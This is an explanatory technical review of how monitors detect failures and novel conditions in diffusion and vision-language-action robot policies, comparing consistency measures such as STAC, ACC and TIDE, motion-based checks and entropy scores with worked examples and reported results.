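# Detecting failure and novelty in diffusion and vision-language-action robot policies

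## How generative robot policies act and how they fail

Runtime failure detection in robotics means noticing, while a robot is working, that the model controlling it is failing at its task or is about to. This model, called the policy, turns camera images, joint readings and sometimes a written instruction into actions. Many current policies for robot arms are generative, which means they sample actions from a learned distribution, much as an image generator samples pictures. These policies can fold laundry and plug in a charger, but they also fail often. A policy has no built-in output to signal failure, so it keeps producing actions until the time runs out or someone stops the robot. A monitor is a separate program that runs alongside the policy and raises an alarm when it detects a problem.

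How often policies fail depends heavily on the task and the hardware. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) trained each of four policies on 100 demonstrations per task, then tested them in 320 trials on a cheap tabletop arm. The best policy completed 56% of its trials and the worst 32.5%. Moving a pen from left to right succeeded in 70% to 95% of trials, depending on the policy, but no policy sorted blocks by colour in more than 10%.

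### From demonstrations to actions

Most of these policies are trained by imitation learning. People steer the robot through a task, often by remote control, while a computer records the camera images and the commands. Training then fits a model that outputs similar commands for similar images. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest form of this training as supervised regression.

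Regression works poorly when people demonstrate the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a model that minimises its average error will choose a path near the mean of the two, which leads straight into the obstacle. *Hyper-DP3* (2026) describes this mode averaging as a source of poor or unsafe behaviour in plain imitation.

Generative models avoid this problem by learning the whole distribution of actions and drawing one sample. A diffusion policy trains a network to predict the random noise added to a demonstrated action sequence, given the noisy sequence and the current observation. At run time, the policy starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise over a fixed number of rounds to produce a usable action sequence. Depending on the starting noise, the path may go left or right. On physical robots, Chi and colleagues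 used 10 rounds per decision, which took a tenth of a second on a consumer graphics card.

Flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, also starts from noise and refines it into actions. Let A be a demonstrated action sequence and ε a noise sample of the same shape. For any number τ between 0 and 1, training forms the blend

A(τ) = (1 − τ)ε + τA

and teaches the network to predict the velocity A − ε, which points from the noise towards the demonstration. To act, the policy begins at τ = 0 with fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity in a few steps to τ = 1.

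A vision-language-action model (VLA) joins an action generator to a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text, so that the policy can follow written instructions. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) attached a 300-million-parameter flow-matching module to a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model and trained the combined model on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. Other VLAs are autoregressive, which means they produce actions one token at a time, as a language model produces text. *ActionCache* (2026) divides the field into these two classes and notes that many recent models use flow matching or another form of diffusion.

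VLAs have since become much larger. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model with 552 billion parameters, yet still generates a new action sequence in about 216 milliseconds on four data-centre GPUs. Reliability has not improved as quickly. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a dissertation by Agia (2026), lists object pose, lighting and the wording of the instruction among the factors that can still disrupt a VLA.

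### One control cycle

A generative policy usually produces an action chunk, a sequence of H future actions, and the robot executes only the first h of them. The cycle goes like this:

1. At time step t the policy receives the latest observation.
2. It samples a chunk of H actions, for steps t to t + H − 1.
3. The robot executes the first h actions.
4. At step t + h the policy receives a new observation and samples a new chunk. The last H − h actions of the old chunk go unused.

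ScaleVLA uses H = 16 and h = 8 on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The first three decisions are then arranged as follows.

| | Steps 0–7 | Steps 8–15 | Steps 16–23 | Steps 24–31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk sampled at step 0 | robot executes | plan only | | |
| Chunk sampled at step 8 | | robot executes | plan only | |
| Chunk sampled at step 16 | | | robot executes | plan only |

Steps 8 to 15 appear in two chunks. The policy plans them first from the images at step 0, then again from the images at step 8. In general, consecutive chunks overlap by H − h steps. If the robot executes only 4 of the 16 actions before the next decision, the overlap grows to 12.

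Predicting actions in chunks saves time because a single pass through a large model covers many control steps. It also keeps consecutive actions consistent. Chi and colleagues point out that if a policy drew every action independently, one action could belong to the path on the left and the next to the path on the right, and the robot would jitter between them. However, chunking slows the robot's reactions, because it does not respond to new images while it works through the h actions. When Chi and colleagues varied h, 8 steps worked best on most of their tasks. π0 samples 50 actions at a time and runs at up to 50 actions a second, so at that rate one chunk covers one second of movement.

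Some systems smooth the motion by averaging the overlapping parts of successive action chunks, as *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes. The commands that reach the motors then no longer match any single sample from the policy, and a monitor added to such a system has to account for this.

### Varied actions are normal

A distribution with several separate peaks is multimodal, and each peak is a mode. Passing the obstacle on the left is one mode and passing it on the right is another. In Push-T, a standard test in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, the robot can likewise go around either side of the block to reach its far side. The diffusion policy of Chi and colleagues took both routes about equally often but kept to one route within each attempt.

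According to *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), the modes in robot demonstrations tend to be distinct alternatives, such as picking up object A or object B first, or grasping from the side or from above. If a monitor samples a hundred action chunks from one image, they may therefore fall into two tight bundles that lie far apart, even if the run is going well. The variance across samples is then large, but it is weak evidence of a problem. Samples scattered throughout the space between the bundles would be more worrying, as would a policy whose plan keeps switching between left and right as the robot approaches an obstacle.

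A policy can change its plan without failing. Early in a run, before the robot has moved far to either side, two successive samples may come from different modes by chance. A monitor that compares one sampled chunk with the next will pick up some of this harmless randomness.

### Novelty and failure

An out-of-distribution (OOD) situation is one unlike the policy's training data; a familiar situation is in-distribution. A policy can succeed or fail in either, which makes four cases, so OOD does not mean failure even though learned models get worse away from their training data. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, measured all four cases in a simulated task where two mobile arms close a box with three lids. For the OOD cases, they scaled the box beyond the range in the demonstrations.

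| Close Box task | Policy succeeds (no alarm wanted) | Policy fails (alarm wanted) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar box sizes | 91% of runs | 9% of runs |
| Unfamiliar box sizes | 41% of runs | 59% of runs |

A failure monitor has to separate failed runs from successful ones (the columns of this table), but a pure novelty detector only separates unfamiliar conditions from familiar ones (the rows). Agia and colleagues tested three detectors that compare a network's embeddings, the vectors of internal activations that represent its input, with embeddings from earlier successful runs. With unfamiliar boxes, all three raised an alarm on every run, whether it failed or succeeded, so a robot that halted at each alarm would have closed none of those boxes.

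That is a serious drawback, because much of the reason for training large policies is to cope with new situations. ScaleVLA succeeds on 96.1% of standard LIBERO runs and on 45.1% of runs in which testers change the objects or the surroundings. A monitor that stopped the robot at every such change would also stop the 45.1% of altered runs that would have succeeded.

Novelty is still evidence of failure, since the failure rate in the box task rose from 9% to 59% when conditions were novel. In another simulated task from the same paper, where the arms cover an object with a cloth, moving the object outside the demonstrated range cut the success rate from 98% to 3%, so a novelty alarm would almost always have been right to predict failure. How well novelty predicts failure depends on the policy and on what has changed, and nobody knows in advance how well it will do so in a new deployment.

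Policies also fail under conditions that are familiar from their demonstrations. Yu and Qiu tested four policies on the same arm and tasks used in the demonstrations, and two of them still failed about two thirds of their trials. A failing run may well reach unfamiliar states later, since few demonstrations show a dropped object, but by then it may be too late to prevent the failure.

### Erratic failures and task progression failures

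Agia and colleagues divide failures into two kinds. In an erratic failure, the policy's plans conflict from one decision to the next. In the box task, for example, the arms move inconsistently when the box is an unusual size and collide with the box or its lids. In a task progression failure, the policy acts consistently but does not advance the task. When the policy fails at the cloth task, the arms typically let go of the cloth before they reach the object. The motion is smooth and successive plans are consistent, but the cloth ends up in the wrong place.

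The two kinds of failure call for different reaction times. An erratic robot may knock things over or leave the scene hard to reset, so the monitor has to raise an alarm quickly. A robot that has stalled, or has put something down in the wrong spot, usually does less harm in the next few seconds, and the monitor may need that time to tell a stall from slow progress.

Real runs do not always fit neatly into one category, and Agia and colleagues acknowledge that their two categories may not cover every failure. Yu and Qiu recorded state mismatches, in which the arm misses its grasp and then continues as though it were holding the object, which fits the description of a task progression failure well. Yu and Qiu also recorded repetition loops, in which the arm repeats a motion or oscillates without making progress. A loop could belong to either category, depending on whether the underlying plans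 conflict. Their protocol assigns one main cause to each failed trial, yet their counts overlap heavily. For π0.5, the strongest policy in the test, 32 of 35 failed trials count as unstable grasps and 32 as repetition loops. The exact shares deserve little weight, but the overlap suggests that one failed run often shows several symptoms.

### The monitoring problem

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. Let T be its time limit, and write O for an observation and A for a sampled chunk. At decision time t the history so far is

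τ_t = (O_0, A_0, O_h, A_h, …, O_t, A_t).

This τ_t is a history, unrelated to the τ of flow matching. A monitor is a function f that maps this history to "ok" or "failure", without access to anything after t. It should output "failure" as early as possible if the policy, left to run until T, would not complete the task.

The correct label therefore applies to the whole rollout, and a single mistake does not determine it. Yu and Qiu counted 26 moments when π0.5 got into difficulty, and the policy recovered without help in 8 of them. Labelling whole rollouts also means researchers don't have to decide exactly when a run went wrong. However, a robot that damages a lid while closing the box can still count as a success.

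Most monitors compute a failure score at each decision, a number that is higher when failure looks more likely, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The threshold comes from a calibration set of successful rollouts, often through conformal prediction, which keeps the rate of false alarms on similar runs below a chosen level.

Researchers then compare the alarms with whether each rollout succeeded or failed. The true positive rate is the share of failed rollouts that raise an alarm at any point, and the true negative rate is the share of successful rollouts that raise none. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, and random guessing scores 0.5. The embedding detectors described above had a true positive rate of 1 and a true negative rate of 0 on unfamiliar boxes, so their balanced accuracy was also 0.5. Plain accuracy can be high even when a monitor is useless. On the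 familiar boxes, where the policy succeeds 91% of the time, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 91% of runs.

AUROC doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. A high AUROC shows that the score ranks rollouts well, but not that anyone can pick a good threshold beforehand.

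Detection time is how far into a failed rollout the first alarm comes, in seconds or as a fraction of T. It means little by itself because, as Römer and colleagues observe, a monitor that flags every run at the first step has a perfect detection time, while one that waits until the last step will probably be accurate but too late to prevent failures. Average detection time also covers only the failures the monitor caught, so a monitor that misses the slow, subtle ones can look faster than it is.

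### Why failure examples are scarce

Römer and colleagues argue that it is often impractical to build a monitor by training a classifier on many failed and successful rollouts. Producing failures on purpose endangers the robot and its surroundings, and the range of possible failures in an open environment is too wide for any collection to cover. Earlier detectors for imitation policies still relied on failed runs. Römer and colleagues cite one that learned to recognise failures from the embeddings of a visual world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop.

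Successful rollouts are much easier to collect, since any team that checks its policy before deployment will produce some. Agia and colleagues calibrated their detectors on 50 successes per simulated task and on only 10 for a physical robot. Successes can support a bound on false alarms, but Agia and colleagues note that a bound on missed failures would also require failed rollouts in the calibration data.

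## Checking whether successive action plans agree

Consecutive action chunks usually overlap, so a monitor can compare the actions that two successive plans assign to the same time steps. When a run is going well, the scene usually develops much in line with the earlier plan, and the new plan continues the old one. When a grasp slips or the policy reaches a state its training data did not cover, the new plan is more likely to conflict with the old one. Repeated conflicts characterize erratic failures, and a monitor can check for them without data from failed runs or access to the policy's internal activations.

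### Comparing batches of plans

Agia and colleagues built the best-known version of this check and named it STAC, for statistical measures of temporal action consistency. With chunks of H actions, of which the robot executes h, it works as follows:

1. At each decision, the monitor samples a batch of chunks from the policy for the current observation. The robot executes only one of them.
2. From every chunk in the previous batch it keeps the last H − h steps, and from every chunk in the new batch the first H − h steps. Both sets now describe the same stretch of time.
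3. It computes a statistical distance between the two sets.
4. It adds this distance to a running total and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold.

In Push-T, Agia and colleagues used H = 16 and h = 8, which leaves 8 overlapping steps, and sampled 256 chunks per decision. In the box-closing task, h was 4, which leaves 12 overlapping steps, and 32 chunks were enough because the demonstrations varied less. They left out the gripper's open-or-close command because noisy or on-off signals can blur the comparison.

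Sampling a batch of plans at each decision takes a lot of compute, but comparing batches filters out the harmless randomness in single plans. Suppose that at two successive decisions, half of the policy's plans pass an obstacle on the left and half pass it on the right. Two plans, one from each decision, will conflict half the time, but the two batches will look the same.

The distance that Agia and colleagues used most is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let x and x′ be plans from the earlier batch and y and y′ plans from the later one, all cut to the overlapping steps. Then

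MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)], with k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / β).

Here E stands for the average over the sampled plans. The function k measures how similar two plans are. It equals 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by β. The first two terms measure how alike the plans are within each batch, and the last term measures how alike they are across batches.

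To apply the formula to the obstacle, we can treat k as 1 for two plans on the same side and 0 for two plans on opposite sides.

| Earlier batch | Later batch | Similarity within earlier | Similarity within later | Similarity across | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All left | All left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half left, half right | All left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
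| All left | All right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

An undecided policy that stays undecided correctly scores 0, and a complete reversal scores 2. In the third row, the distance rises to 0.5 even though the policy has only settled on a side, which must happen in every successful run past an obstacle. The threshold partly accounts for this because it comes from successful runs, which also contain such moments.

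Agia and colleagues also tried the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares probability densities. The density of a diffusion policy's plans is hard to compute, so they estimated it by placing a small Gaussian on each sampled plan and adding the Gaussians up. The forward version averages log(new density / old density) over the new plans, so it is large when the policy now plans something that was improbable a moment ago. If the old plans were split evenly between left and right and the policy then settles on the left, the density there doubles and the forward divergence is log 2, about 0.69. The reverse version averages log(old density / new density) over the old plans. It becomes very large in this example because the new density is almost zero around the old plans that went right.

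Summing the distances over the rollout lets the monitor detect slight but constant jitter, as well as conflicts that are ordinary on their own but more frequent than in successful runs.

### STAC's results in simulation

Agia and colleagues tested STAC on diffusion policies. In Push-T, they created unfamiliar conditions by changing the size and proportions of the block. STAC was the only method to exceed a balanced accuracy of 0.90. Variance across sampled plans was a poor detector of failure in this multimodal task. A detector based on embeddings did well, but only because failures happened to coincide with unfamiliar blocks.

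Another competitor in the same test shows why the distance between distributions matters. It sampled a batch at the new decision, found the plan closest to the one the robot was already executing, and used the gap between the two as its score. In principle this should cope with several modes, because only the best match counts. In Push-T it still raised more false alarms than STAC and did worse than detectors that ignored time altogether. The box task, where the failures are mostly erratic, shows the same weakness when the boxes have unfamiliar sizes:

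| Detector on Close Box | True positive rate, familiar boxes | True negative rate, familiar boxes | True positive rate, unfamiliar boxes | True negative rate, unfamiliar boxes | Accuracy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC with MMD | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Gap to the closest new plan | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Distance between the policy's embeddings | 0.25 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

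STAC detected nearly every failure and raised no alarm in 93% of the successful runs with unfamiliar boxes. The choice of distance mattered little, with forward KL reaching an accuracy of 0.92 and reverse KL 0.95. With unfamiliar boxes, though, STAC took an average of 14.7 seconds of the task's 24-second limit to raise its first alarm, compared with 7.2 seconds with familiar boxes.

The box task alone is weak evidence that STAC is better than other detectors that use a diffusion policy's output. Two detectors that measure how well the diffusion model can reproduce its own sampled actions reached accuracies of 0.94 and 0.95 on this task. Agia and colleagues suggest that these detectors benefit because actions vary less in this task. Both performed worse than STAC in Push-T.

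STAC also depends on how far apart the two decisions are. In Push-T it caught 95% of failures when the robot executed 8 actions per chunk, 78% with 4 actions and 61% with 2. The scene hardly changes in two steps, so the policy has little reason to revise its plan, even though shorter execution leaves more overlapping steps, which should help. The number of actions predicted per chunk mattered less. On the box task, accuracy was 0.93 with 8 or 12 predicted actions and 0.98 with 16.

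### One plan per decision

Drawing 256 chunks at every decision is practical for a small diffusion policy but slow for a large VLA. *SAFE* (2025), which proposes a detector trained on failed runs, therefore included two faster versions of STAC in its comparisons, one that sampled 10 chunks per decision and another, STAC-Single, that sampled one.

With a single plan on each side, the MMD formula shrinks to 2 − 2k(x, y). The score then depends only on the distance between two plans, and the protection against harmless differences between modes is gone. One would expect STAC-Single to do worse, but it did better with two of the three combinations of policy and benchmark. These are the AUROC scores on simulated tasks that *SAFE* held out for testing:

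| Policy and benchmark | STAC, 10 chunks | STAC-Single |
|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST (an autoregressive variant of π0) on LIBERO | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| π0 on LIBERO | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| A reimplementation of π0 on SimplerEnv | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The score of 0.48 for π0 on LIBERO is no better than guessing, and *SAFE* does not explain it. Ten plans may be too few to describe a distribution with several modes, given that the original used 256 in such tasks. But a larger batch would not guarantee a better monitor, because the kernel width β may also matter. *SAFE* fixed β at 1 throughout, whereas the original adjusted it to the data in tasks with more varied actions.

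Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, developed a single-plan measure specifically for VLAs, called action chunk consistency (ACC). It takes the unexecuted end of the chunk that the robot has just been following and compares it with the start of the new chunk. It looks only at the planned position of the gripper in three dimensions. For each dimension d, it first computes a scale

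v_d = the largest minus the smallest position in the new plan over the overlapping steps,

with a small minimum value v_min so that the scale never gets close to zero. The score at one decision is then

ŝ = the average, over all dimensions and overlapping steps, of |old position − new position| / v_d.

Seligmann and colleagues call v_d a velocity, and it does grow with the arm's speed, because a faster arm moves farther in the same number of steps. Dividing by v_d makes a one-centimetre disagreement count for more during a slow, precise insertion than during a fast sweep across the table.

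In an invented one-dimensional example, two successive plans overlap for three steps, and the old plan puts the gripper at 10, 12 and 14 cm. If the new plan puts it at 10.5, 12.5 and 14.5 cm, the plans differ by 0.5 cm at every step. The new plan spans 4 cm, so the score is 0.5 / 4 = 0.125. If the new plan instead puts the gripper at 10, 8 and 6 cm, the gripper is about to reverse direction. The differences are 0, 4 and 8 cm, which average 4 cm, and the new plan again spans 4 cm, so the score is 4 / 4 = 1.0.

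Policies do sometimes change their plans in runs that succeed, so ACC smooths the score over time:

s_t = 0.9 × (previous smoothed score) + 0.1 × ŝ_t.

Suppose the smoothed score has settled at 0.125, the alarm threshold is 0.5, and from now on every new plan contradicts the one before it and scores 1.0.

| Conflicting decisions in a row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
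| Smoothed score | 0.125 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

The alarm comes at the sixth conflicting decision. If the policy replans every half second, that is two and a half seconds after the first conflict. A single change of plan lifts the smoothed score only to 0.21, after which it sinks back towards 0.125. Heavy smoothing thus buys tolerance of isolated changes at the price of delay, and Seligmann and colleagues measured this trade-off on one of their physical tasks: more smoothing made detection more accurate but later. (Anyone implementing ACC should note that the paper's appendix lists the smoothing value as 0.1 rather than 0.9. It appears to count the weight on the new score.)

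Scaling by velocity helped most in simulation. Seligmann and colleagues used LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes, and judged detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the true positive rate, so a perfect detector scores 1. For X-VLA, a policy with 0.9 billion parameters, scaling raised the area from 0.75 to 0.96 on the long tasks. On physical robots, the gain was usually small, and in one task the score fell. Performance on the physical robots also dropped sharply when the minimum v_min was below 0.01, because the division magnified the noise of an arm standing still.

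Whether ACC is better than STAC depends on the policy. With 32 samples per decision on LIBERO-Plus, STAC averaged 1.00 and ACC 0.96 for X-VLA, while STAC averaged 0.45 and ACC 0.75 for π0.5. Seligmann and colleagues describe STAC as more accurate on this benchmark, but their figures support that only for X-VLA. On physical robots, ACC did better in 9 of 12 combinations of task and policy. They attribute this to STAC also comparing plans the robot never started, which appear and disappear while the policy is choosing between modes. ACC checks only whether the policy is keeping to the plan already under way. This explanation is consistent with the third row of the MMD table above, though no experiment in the paper isolates the effect.

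### Replanning at every step

*Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a policy that draws no random samples when it runs. Its main policy is ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), which outputs exactly one chunk for each observation. STAC would have no distribution of chunks to compare, because every chunk in a batch would be the same. However, a change of plan can't be the result of an unlucky draw.

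ACT produces a new chunk at every time step and averages the overlapping predictions to smooth the motion. The detector, called TIDE, compares the new chunk with this running average:

TIDE = the mean of (averaged plan − new plan)² over all overlapping steps and action dimensions.

Averaging successive chunks relies on them roughly agreeing, so TIDE tests whether they do. It does not smooth the score over time, so a single value above the threshold triggers an alarm.

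Zheng and colleagues argue that the score should stay low in a healthy run. Suppose that, in states covered by the demonstrations, the policy's plan changes by at most L times the change in its observation, and the observation changes by at most ε per step. Then consecutive plans differ by at most about Lε, and the squared difference is at most about L²ε². Outside those states, the plan may change much faster, and the score can jump. The argument also assumes that the policy has essentially one mode in each state. If it has two, a tiny change in the image may flip the plan from one to the other, and the bound no longer holds even though nothing is wrong.

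TIDE does spike in successful runs, mostly when the robot finishes one part of a task and starts the next, so the choice of threshold is unusually important. When Zheng and colleagues set it so that 5% of the individual scores from successful calibration runs lay above it, balanced accuracy averaged 0.51, about as good as guessing. When only 0.1% lay above it, balanced accuracy rose to 0.95. The lower threshold did badly because a single score above it is enough for a false alarm. A successful 20-second run at 30 time steps a second has 600 scores, and on average 30 of them would exceed that threshold.

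With the strict threshold, TIDE caught 92% of failures and raised no alarm in 98% of successful runs across six tasks on a physical two-armed robot. The best competing detector, which scores how unfamiliar the policy's inputs and outputs look, had a similar true positive rate of 91% but a true negative rate of only 66%. When Zheng and colleagues replaced ACT's output stage with flow matching, which samples at random, unlike the original, the mean of TIDE's true positive and true negative rates was again 95%. The tests were small, however, with only 20 rollouts per task, and the success rates suggest that each true positive rate rests on fewer than ten failures.

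Towel folding was the exception, with half of the failures missed. Cloth moves less predictably than rigid objects, so successive plans agree less even when the folding goes well. This widens the normal range of scores, and a failure is detected only if its score exceeds that range. Demonstrations that showed several ways to do a task did not always cause this problem. In a simulated task where people had closed the two doors of a fridge in different orders, TIDE reached a balanced accuracy of 0.94.

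After an alarm, the robot returns to an earlier point where the task was on track and tries again. Across the six tasks, this raised ACT's success rate from 67% to 80%, and from 18% to 77% when a person kept interfering with the objects. The choice of restart point mattered more than the choice of detector. Under interference, success fell from 77% to 68% when the competing detector replaced TIDE, and to 21% when a simpler rule chose the restart point.

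### Watching the motion alone

Some monitors ignore the plans and examine only the actions that the policy sends to the motors. They need no overlap between chunks and work with any policy, including one that runs on a remote server. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, tested several such measures with a toolkit called SafeContract:

- The direction reversal rate is the share of time steps and joints at which the commanded motion changes direction.
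- Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so it is high when motion is abrupt.
- Momentum coherence measures whether each change in the action points the same way as the change before it.
- Velocity violations count how often a command exceeds a speed limit derived from the demonstrations.

Gupta applied them to three policies in simulation. A diffusion policy and VQ-BeT, which builds its actions from a learned set of discrete codes, performed Push-T. ACT controlled two arms, with 14 joints in total, to pass a cube from one arm to the other. The scores are AUROCs for telling failed episodes from successful ones.

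| Measure | VQ-BeT, Push-T | Diffusion policy, Push-T | ACT, cube transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction reversal rate | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Momentum coherence | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Velocity violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Jerk detects failures well for VQ-BeT but not at all for the diffusion policy. Gupta attributes this to how each policy generates actions. VQ-BeT switches between discrete codes, which produces sudden jumps, so its failures are jerky and oscillating. Diffusion removes noise gradually, which smooths the motion, so the robot looks calm when it fails and tends to stall. A jerk monitor tuned on VQ-BeT and then moved to a diffusion policy would miss failures without any warning.

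Speed limits are the worst of these checks at detecting task failure, and they were almost useless for the diffusion policy and ACT. For the diffusion policy, episodes with more violations were slightly more likely to succeed, because successful runs involved larger and more decisive movements. According to Gupta, speed limits are the most common safety check in VLA deployment code, and they may well prevent damage to the robot.

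Gupta concludes that no single monitor works for every architecture. The table supports a narrower claim, since the reversal rate scored highest of the four measures for all three policies. This is plausible because a policy that keeps changing its plan will often make the arm turn back, so reversals reflect the same inconsistency that STAC and ACC look for in the plans. ACT ran on a different task from the other two policies, so its scores mix the effect of the architecture with the effect of the task. Each measure also covers a whole episode, including whatever the robot did after things had gone wrong, so an AUROC of 0.93 at the end of an episode doesn't show that the reversal rate would have given useful warning halfway through. Gupta did not test the measures on physical robots.

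### Failures in which the plans agree

If a policy is consistently wrong, its plans agree with one another and the score stays low. The clearest case is the cloth task, where STAC caught only 12% of failures. It caught 65% in a separate set of box-closing runs, which Agia and colleagues chose because most of the failures were in task progression. Lowering the threshold would help little with the missed failures, because their plans are about as consistent as those in successful runs, so the detector would flag more successful runs too.

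Seligmann and colleagues report similar gaps for ACC. Successive plans may not conflict when a robot confidently stops or does something other than what it was instructed to do. ACC was also weaker when the policy repeated the same failed attempt in a loop or fell back on a default motion unrelated to the scene. A loop can look erratic to a person watching, even though each plan follows smoothly from the one before.

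False alarms occur when the plan changes for a good reason. A policy may settle on one of two routes, move from grasping to placing, or correct its course after a small slip and then succeed. Calibrating on successful runs accounts for these changes only if they occur about as often in those runs as in later use. A policy that works in unfamiliar surroundings but corrects itself more often there will trigger more false alarms.

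All the plan-based measures also need chunks that overlap. A robot that executes every action in a chunk before it replans leaves nothing to compare. OpenVLA predicts only one action at a time, so *SAFE* could not test STAC or STAC-Single on it. ACC worked better when chunks shared more steps, although Seligmann and colleagues found that even one shared step carried some signal. An operator can create overlap by having the robot execute fewer actions per chunk, but the policy must then run more often. *ActProbe* (2026) feeds a similar overlap error into a trained detector. When a policy has no overlapping chunks, it uses the squared difference between consecutive actions instead. This difference measures how abruptly the robot moves, so a fast but correct motion also raises it.

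## Measuring how uncertain the policy is at one moment

Consistency checks need at least two decisions with overlapping chunks, but a monitor can also work from a single decision. It can sample many chunks from the same observation and measure their spread, test how well the model reproduces its own plan, or read token probabilities if the model produces tokens. These methods all assume that a policy about to fail has no clear plan.

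### Variance and entropy

Variance, the obvious measure of spread, is misleading when a task allows several good plans. In an invented example, a monitor samples 32 chunks and records the gripper's sideways position in each at one future step. Policy A can pass an obstacle on either side, so 16 samples lie very close to −10 cm and 16 very close to +10 cm. Policy B's samples are spread evenly over 8 cm. The monitor groups the positions into 1 cm bins, finds the share p of samples in each bin and computes the entropy, −Σ p ln p.

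| | Occupied bins | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A, two tight modes | 2 | 100 cm² | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Policy B, even spread | 8 | about 5 cm² | ln 8 ≈ 2.08 |

Policy A looks almost twenty times as uncertain as policy B when measured by variance, although each of A's samples belongs to a clear plan. Entropy depends on how many bins the samples fill, not how far apart the bins are, so only entropy shows that policy B is less certain.

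Variance also does badly where competing modes are a smaller problem. In the box-closing task, Agia and colleagues found that the variance of sampled actions detected only 26% of failures, while STAC detected 99%. The samples at each decision were apparently similar, but the plan changed between decisions, and no measure of spread at a single moment can detect that change. On a physical robot pushing a chair under a table, variance detected 6 of 10 failures and STAC detected 8, each with one false alarm in 10 successful runs.

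### Action-chunk entropy

Römer and colleagues turned the entropy idea into a failure score called action-chunk entropy (ACE). It works like this:

1. Before deployment, the monitor finds the range of gripper positions in the calibration set along each of the three axes. A fixed fraction of each range becomes the width of a cell.
2. At each decision, it samples a batch of chunks. Römer and colleagues used between 30 and 256, depending on the task.
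3. For each future step i, it sorts the sampled positions into three-dimensional cells and computes the share p(i, c) of samples in each cell c.
4. It computes the entropy at each step and adds up the results over all H steps.

ACE = Σ_i [ −Σ_c p(i, c) log₂ p(i, c) ]

With base-2 logarithms, policy A scores 1 bit per step and policy B scores 3 bits.

ACE uses gripper positions even when the policy outputs joint angles or velocities, because uncertainty about position is easier to interpret, for example as uncertainty about where to grasp an object. Adding the gripper's orientation didn't help. A score based only on position can't measure uncertainty about when to close the gripper.

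Treating each step separately keeps the batch size practical, whereas a histogram over whole chunks would have so many cells that nearly every sample would fall in its own. But treating steps separately ignores how they depend on each other within a chunk. Suppose half the sampled chunks stay left for 8 steps and half stay right. Each step contributes 1 bit, so ACE is 8 bits. If every chunk instead jumps between left and right at random from step to step, each step still has about half its samples on each side. ACE is again about 8 bits, although the first policy has two consistent plans and the second has none. The entropy of the whole chunk would be 1 bit in the first case and 8 bits in the second.

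Entropy also grows with the number of good alternatives. Six tight, equally likely modes give log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, nearly as much as policy B's scattered actions. Calibrating on successful runs accounts for this by raising the threshold, but Römer and colleagues acknowledge that a higher threshold may miss more failures.

They compared ACE with STAC on three simulated tasks and two physical ones:

| Task | ACE: true positive rate | ACE: true negative rate | STAC: true positive rate | STAC: true negative rate |
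|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| Push-T | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (physical) | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Pushing a chair (physical) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.83 |

ACE caught far more failures than STAC but raised an alarm in 44% of successful runs. Its average balanced accuracy was 0.74, compared with 0.68 for STAC. The thresholds explain part of the difference between the methods. Römer and colleagues gave each method the type of threshold that suited it best on a measure that rewards early alarms, which meant a sensitive threshold that changes over the run for ACE and a stricter, constant one for STAC. They also replaced STAC's running total with a sum over the last 15 decisions. In their tests, STAC's balanced accuracy on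 Push-T was 0.71, whereas Agia and colleagues had reported more than 0.90 with the running total.

ACE is also less of a single-moment signal in practice than its definition suggests. Entropy often rises briefly in successful runs, so Römer and colleagues summed the score over a sliding window, and the best window covered 45 decisions. Push-T runs last at most 38 decisions and chair runs at most 22, so on those tasks the window included the entire run so far.

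### The diffusion loss

The spread of a policy's samples can also understate uncertainty, because it reflects the variety the policy learned from its demonstrations. In a state the policy has never seen, the samples may all be the same wrong action. A common remedy is to train several policies on the same task and measure how much their actions differ, since the actions should match only where the demonstrations showed what to do. But like variance, this measure fails at a fork, where one policy may go left and another right.

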